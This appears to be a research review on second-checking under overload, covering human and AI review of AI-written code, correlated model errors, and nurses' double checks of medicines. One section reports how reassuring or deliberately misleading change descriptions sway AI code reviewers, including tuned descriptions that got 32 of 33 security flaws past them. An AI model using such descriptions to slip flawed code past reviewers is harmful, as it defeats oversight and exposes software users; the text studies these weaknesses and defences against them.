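The clearest evidence of overload comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 of the company's pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests more than tripled from early 2025, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as much to review. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a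 human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

The reviewers don't appear to have neglected AI-written code more than other code, as we would expect if they had simply trusted it too much. Among changes by the same author in the same month, and allowing for size, AI-written ones were about as likely as others to receive a human review. They also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the final merge. This fits overload better than special trust in AI-written code. The reviewers may still have relied on the AI's *reviews*, which covered most of the code by then, but the records can't show how much.

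The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, which counts against a sudden fall in quality. But that share does not reflect bugs that nobody has noticed.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' changes to open-source projects over seven months. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same period.

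Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, partly because the people whose approval rates rose most also wrote fewer comments. But better code would have the same effect, because reviewers who find fewer problems have less to write. The AI agents were updated during those months, but the rise followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the date, which is some evidence that the updates weren't the main cause. However, experienced reviewers may also have learned which tasks the agents do well and given them more of those tasks.

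Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests on GitHub had no review. Among those with a review, 59% had only AI reviewers. The lack of human review does not seem specific to AI-written code. In a comparison with human-written code in the same projects, the published counts imply that at least one person reviewed 30% of the AI-written changes and 31% of the human-written ones. The comments differed more. About 26% of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, compared with 2% on human-written changes.

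It also isn't clear that reviewers are seeing worse code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs to the changes that introduced them and found a significant difference between AI agents and people in only one quarter of the period it covered. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), an automatic checker flagged more problems in human-written Python code than in code from two of the models, but fewer than in code from a third model. The paper also found that people and models tend to make different kinds of mistakes, so a reviewer who looks for the mistakes colleagues usually make might miss some of an AI's, even with plenty of time.

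*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that there is little evidence on whether people approve AI-written and human-written changes by different standards. A company could measure misplaced trust directly by planting known bugs in ordinary changes, randomly labeling the author of each change as a person or an AI, and counting how many bugs pass review at different workloads.

### Models that read a reassuring description

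A company that runs out of human reviewers can have a second model review the first one's code. The second model doesn't get tired, but other text in its input can influence its verdict, as clinicians' diagnoses did in the medical experiments. Review tools commonly send the model a change's title and description along with the code.

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code had a security flaw. They kept the code the same and changed one part of the accompanying text to make it reassuring or alarming. Some versions described the code's author as a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer, and others included an earlier analysis that had found the code safe or vulnerable. The researchers also varied the task wording, for example by asking the model to confirm that the code met security standards or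 to identify threats.

All eight models changed some of their verdicts. The average gap between the reassuring and alarming versions, as the researchers measured it, was 33.2% for the wording of the task, 23.5% for the earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author. Most models flagged less code after reassuring text, though a few flagged more when that text was about the author or the earlier verdict.

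The alarming versions made the models flag more code, both flawed and safe, without making them better at telling the two apart. The models often called code vulnerable without identifying the real flaw. The random labels in the face-matching experiment affected people in much the same way. So warning a model that a junior developer wrote the code is a poor substitute for a better check. The effect may be smaller in practice, because the researchers limited each explanation to ten words, which may have restricted the models' reasoning.

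*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises tests of change descriptions, which have given mixed results. In one, researchers repeatedly refined misleading descriptions until the AI reviewers missed 32 of 33 real security flaws. Blunt reassurance could backfire by making the models suspicious. Another test, with 100 samples, found that misleading comments inside the code had no significant effect on leading models. A description tuned to deceive is a much harder test than an ordinary author's confident summary, so the first result is weak evidence about everyday reviews, but it is more relevant to projects that accept changes from strangers.

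*Trusting the Tool* reports that separating the code from comments that nobody could verify worked better than telling the model to distrust them. Software that removes these comments could still pass on the original request, so that the model knows what the code is for.

### Checking in a separate context

A model's *context* is all the text it has in front of it when it answers. If its first answer is still in the context when it checks its work, that answer can anchor the check. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala et al., 2023) describes an early remedy. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the draft, answers those questions, and then revises the draft.

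In the simplest version, the model does all of this in one text, so it can see the draft while it answers the questions. In the *factored* version, it answers the questions without seeing the draft. Suppose the draft claims that a function returns an empty list when it finds no matches. The question would be "What does this function return when it finds no matches?", and a model that can see the draft may just repeat the claim. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that the simplest version reduced false statements, and that separating the steps improved results further on all three tasks.

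This is a form of blind second review in which the same model does both reviews. It is not completely blind, because the questions come from the draft. It can correct a false claim in the draft but may miss something the draft left out, much as the developers given GPT-4's review tended to neglect the code it hadn't mentioned. To find omissions, the second review has to start from the original task.

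In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) set up a review of this kind with recent models. Three Claude 5.5 models each reviewed 90 proposed fixes that AI agents had written for Django, a tool for building websites. Each model received the bug report and the code and could write and run its own tests, but it didn't see the messages of the agent that wrote the fix. All 90 fixes had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard.

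The largest model, Opus 5.5, accepted 67% of the wrong fixes at its lowest effort setting and 45% at the highest setting tested. It rejected only two of the 35 correct fixes at either setting. A high-effort review is still useful, even though it misses nearly half of the wrong fixes. If one fix in six is wrong, 83% are correct without a review, and about 91% of those Opus accepts at high effort are correct.

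Some of those acceptances may have been reasonable, because the bug reports for 32 of the 55 wrong fixes may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. The study also had no group of reviewing models that saw the author's messages, so it can't show how much hiding them helped. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes software that uses AI reviews of this kind.

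Hiding the author's messages doesn't remove what a model remembers from its training. Given only the bug reports, Opus reproduced about two-thirds of the new lines in the official fixes, so it had probably seen many of them before. Opus accepted 71% of the wrong fixes in reviews where memory of the official fix seemed to determine its verdict, compared with 46% in the other reviews. Wrong fixes may have looked right because they resembled the remembered ones. Harder cases might also have led to both more reliance on memory and more mistakes.

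### Why a similar model can repeat the error

Two models that never see each other's answers may still have learned the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers that hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice questions. On a public ranking of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. On another ranking, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

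This measure shows how many of the models' shared errors a comparison of answers would expose, whereas the error correlation ρ concerns how often both models are wrong at all. Suppose both models are wrong on 100 questions. If they choose wrong answers at random, they disagree on about 67, and an arbiter can look at those. At the rate Kim and colleagues measured, they disagree on only 40, and the other 60 pass as confirmed. With a yes-or-no decision such as approving a change, every shared error passes, because two wrong verdicts are always the same.

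Models from the same company tended to share more wrong answers, as did models built on the same underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. So although better models make fewer mistakes, a second one may catch a smaller share of those that remain. Kim and colleagues also had some models grade others. A grader marked a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

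A small experiment in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) shows how this can happen in code review. One program calculated how much reserve fuel an aircraft must carry. The rules require 30 minutes' worth for jets and 45 for piston-engined aircraft, but the program swapped the two figures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the bug in all five of its reviews, which described the swapped figures as the official ones. Models from OpenAI and Amazon also missed it every time, while Google's Gemini caught it every time, so choosing a reviewer from another company helped only when the reviewer was Gemini. None of the 20 reviews of a different program caught that it broke a rule about medical diagnosis codes.

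Automatic tests based on the correct rules caught all five bugs in this experiment. The comparison favors the tests, because the people who wrote them knew where the bugs were. Newer models may also have learned these rules. But no model can learn a company's unpublished rules from public training data, so a second model will lack them just as the first does, unless someone includes them in its instructions. In another of Zietsman's experiments, the programs' descriptions accidentally contained the correct rules, and the model could find the bugs by comparing the code with the description.

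## Double checks of medicines and of a robot's inspection work

A second reviewer who barely looks at a case will miss errors whether or not the first answer is visible. Medicine checks and factory inspection are good places to study this because observers can watch what the second nurse does, and software can record where an inspector looks.

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before one of them gives the dose. In an *independent* double check, which is a blind second review, each nurse separately reads the prescription, works out the dose and examines the medicine without knowing what the other has concluded. In a *primed* check, which is a visible second review, the first nurse tells the second what to expect. *Independent Double Checks*, from the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe and a vial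 and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?", which the second nurse can answer yes to without opening the patient's chart.

Independent double checks protect best against slips such as a miscalculation, which a second person will rarely repeat. They protect less against a badly designed label, which can mislead both nurses.

### What nurses did on a hospital's wards

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) sent trained observers to nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney. The observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children and recorded how the nurses carried out each check. A reviewer who didn't know which doses two nurses had checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts. Errors included wrong drugs and doses, but also departures from the manufacturer's instructions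 or the hospital's rules, so many were minor.

The hospital required an independent check for most medicines. Its written policy included a flow chart and prohibited nurses from sharing details of the medicine before or during the check.

| | Check required | Check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Independent check | 36 (1.0%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Primed check | 3,296 (92.5%) | 409 (25.9%) |
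| No check, or an incomplete one | 231 (6.5%) | 1,161 (73.6%) |
| Errors per 100 doses with a double check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses without | 71 | 37 |

Nurses independently checked only one in a hundred of the doses that required an independent check. But they nearly always did some kind of check, so an audit that counted signatures would have found good compliance. The signatures, like the two confirmations that European law requires for a biometric match, show that two people took part but not what the second one did.

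Where the rule required a double check, errors were about as common with one as without. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. Where the check was optional, the odds were 29% lower with one, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance. Both results are essentially about primed checks, because independent checks were so rare that the researchers couldn't estimate their effect and counted them with the primed ones.

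Each check took 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, not counting the time spent finding that nurse. Across the hospital, this came to about 133 hours of nursing time a day.

English hospitals seem to have a similar gap between rule and practice. Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, examined the policies of 82 hospital trusts. Of these, 52 required the check to be independent, but only 21 explained how to do a double check or why independence matters. They also asked the trusts' medication safety officers how often practice followed policy. Of the 48 who responded, only 4% said "always", and the most common answer was "some of the time". One officer thought staff often ask "can you check this morphine?" when they should ask "what is this?"

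The Sydney policy was detailed and nurses there still primed each other, so vague policies can't be the whole explanation. ISMP cites a 2016 study in which three-quarters of practitioners preferred to do the check together and only a quarter thought independence was essential. Many nurses may think it helpful to tell a colleague what is in the syringe.

### Why checked and unchecked doses are hard to compare

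The Sydney researchers observed ordinary work rather than assigning checks at random, so double-checked doses may have differed from the others in ways that affect errors. Suppose nurses ask for a check mainly when a dose is tricky, and 40 of every 100 tricky doses would contain an error. If the check removes a quarter of those errors, 30 remain. If 30 of every 100 simpler, unchecked doses also contain an error, the check will look useless even though it prevented ten errors.

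The opposite can happen too. When the check was optional, nurses were less likely to ask for one if they were doing two things at once. A nurse with time to ask for a check may also have had time to prepare the dose carefully, which would make the check look more useful than it was. But nurses with less than two years' experience asked most often, and if they also made more mistakes, this would hide some of the check's benefit.

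Westbrook and colleagues adjusted for 13 factors, including experience and multitasking, but they couldn't measure a nurse's doubt about a particular dose. Where double checks were compulsory, the comparison also depended on just 231 doses for which nurses had skipped all or part of the check, and those doses may have been unusual.

Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024) studied a children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring independent double checks for most medicines, and found no difference in errors or harm. However, other things may have changed over the same period. And if nurses there had mostly been priming each other, as in Sydney, the unit gave up very little independent checking.

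### Errors planted in simulations

Simulations avoid much of this problem because researchers can assign the checks at random and plant the errors themselves. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single or double checking while they treated a simulated patient with sepsis. With a single check, 54% noticed that they had the wrong vial, compared with 100% with a double check. For a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, the figures were 9% and 33%.

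The 33% is seven pairs out of 21 and the 9% is two out of 22, so the difference could be due to chance. Most pairs missed the wrong dose even with a double check, probably because noticing it takes a calculation, whereas noticing a wrong vial only takes reading the label. Westbrook and colleagues add that the second nurse sometimes made things worse by reassuring a colleague who was rightly worried. The trial compared one check with two, so it can't show whether independent checks work better than primed ones.

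*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes a later simulation that made paired nurses check independently. The 82 nurses, from two children's hospitals, checked medicines both alone and in pairs, and some of the doses contained planted errors.

| Planted errors caught | One nurse | Independent pair |
|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66% | 78% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73% | 67% |
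| More experienced | 63% | 83% |

Independent checking clearly helped the experienced nurses. The fall among the less experienced nurses could be due to chance, but they certainly gained much less than they should have. If each nurse in a pair had checked as well as those working alone, and their misses had been uncorrelated, the pair would have caught about 93% of the errors.

Shared gaps in knowledge may explain part of this shortfall, but reduced effort seems to have contributed. The less experienced nurses were 26% better at detecting errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. A first checker has no earlier answer to copy, so anchoring can't explain the difference.

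Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors when working in pairs than when working alone, and argues that hospitals should stop routinely requiring double checks. The 10% appears to describe each nurse's own performance, because the pairs caught more errors than single nurses did. The case against routine checks depends more on the time they take. An independent check added about five minutes per set of medicines, and the nurses said it wasn't feasible on a busy ward.

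### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

*Social loafing* means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether people do this when their partner is a robot. They analysed the work of 42 students who searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked components and soldering faults. One group worked alone. The other received boards that a robot arm had apparently already inspected, with red marks around the defects. The inspection was staged, using marks the researchers had chosen in advance.

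The images were blurred except inside a small window that participants moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of each board they uncovered and for how long. The robot's marks were correct for all 72 defects in the first three quarters of the experiment, but it missed five of the 24 defects in the last quarter. People working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3.

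The share of these defects that people missed rose from 15% to 34%. The evidence is fairly weak because, with so few participants, the difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which checks only whether the robot makes people perform worse.

The two groups did not differ on any measure of effort. Both uncovered about 90% of each image, spent about 19 seconds on an image at the beginning and 11 by the end, and said that they had tried hard and felt responsible for the result. Because the robot made all its mistakes in the last quarter, the experiment can't show whether attention had faded gradually or had been lower from the start.

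Cymek and colleagues think that people who worked after the robot kept moving the window but paid less attention to what it showed. Nurses can also look at a mistake without recognising it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that a double check could have stopped but that reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong.

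Alternatively, the students may have treated the absence of a mark as evidence that a board was sound, and so marked only more obvious faults. That inference would have been reasonable after 72 correct marks, and it would be closer to anchoring than to reduced effort. To separate the two explanations, the experiment would have needed a third group that knew the robot had inspected the boards but couldn't see its marks.

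The robot's marks still helped. Assuming nobody removed a correct mark, the robot and the person together missed about two of the 96 defects, while people working alone missed about 19. If the person had searched without seeing the marks, and had done as well as people did alone, the robot and the person together would have missed about one.

### Expecting someone else to catch the error

An inspector who can't see the robot's marks might still search less carefully, trusting that the robot had found everything. Experiments with two people monitoring the same automation show this effect more clearly. In Cymek, Jahn and Manzey's *Monitoring and cross-checking automation*, 36 people worked in a simulated chemical plant control room, where one of their tasks was to check a highly reliable automated process. Some were solely responsible for this task and others shared it with a partner. Both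 groups monitored the same kind of automation, so anchoring on its decisions shouldn't by itself make people with a partner check less.

Yet people in experiments of this kind checked less when they had a partner. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), they checked so much less that two partners together covered no more of the automation's decisions than one person working alone. Two earlier aviation studies also found that two-person crews detected no more autopilot failures than individuals.

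Blinding may be enough in other settings. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search simulated mammograms for a hidden letter E. In the blind experiment, they knew that another person was inspecting the same images but couldn't see that person's marks. They spent as much time as people working alone and found at least as many targets, whether they inspected first or second.

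In a separate experiment, the second inspectors could see marks they thought the first inspectors had made. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between the first and second inspectors was statistically significant. The second inspectors also raised fewer false alarms than either other group.

Cymek found that pairs detected about the same share of targets in the last quarter of both experiments, at 70% with blind review and 67% when the second inspectors had earlier seen marks. This doesn't show that visible review is as good as blind review, because the second inspectors saw no marks during that quarter. The earlier marks also came from a scripted colleague, not from the first inspectors whose results Cymek combined with theirs.

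The inspectors in the blind experiment were strangers who did not know how good their partners were. Nurses usually know whom they are working with, and a junior nurse may expect an experienced colleague to notice any mistake. This could explain why the inspectors in Cymek's laboratory kept up their effort when they worked independently, but the less experienced nurses apparently did not.

### Getting the second checker to do the work

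One remedy is to require an answer that the second checker can't give without doing the work. A nurse who has to write down a dose before seeing the first nurse's figure must calculate it. Blinding works well here because it prevents copying the first figure, the easiest way to avoid the calculation. It does less for a visual search, since an inspector can still report "no defects" after hardly looking.

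Specific instructions can help too. ISMP cites a simulation in which second nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% when the checklist prompted them to verify the patient's identity.

Making each person accountable for their own work might also preserve effort. In Cymek's experiment with visible marks, the first inspectors knew a colleague would see their work and spent somewhat longer on each image than people working alone, though the difference could be due to chance. Cymek also suggests giving people feedback on their own performance. A hospital could do this by recording the second nurse's answer separately to see which nurse missed an error.

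Planted errors could give second checkers a reason to keep looking. Airport scanners already insert fake weapons into X-ray images of bags so that screeners see threats more often. The evidence for using planted errors in second review is indirect. In one experiment that Cymek describes, people checking a document spent less time and missed more errors when the first checker had been highly reliable, but not when the first checker had been less reliable. Planted errors should have an effect similar to that of a less reliable first checker, because they make it less safe to assume that the first checker found everything.

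Planting a wrong dose on a ward would be dangerous if the second nurse missed it, so hospitals would have to plant errors in simulations or in the pharmacy, before the medicine leaves. ISMP reports that researchers have put artificial errors into medication carts and sample pharmacy orders, and that independent checks caught 95% of them. This result shows how well the checkers did, but not whether the planted errors made them more careful.

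A hospital could also require fewer checks and do them properly. ISMP recommends independent checks only for selected high-risk tasks and prefers barcode scanning at the bedside to confirm the drug, dose and patient. Halligan (2025) describes an English research programme that will observe how nurses carry out double checks, measure the cost, and then test a procedure for safe single-checking in a controlled trial.
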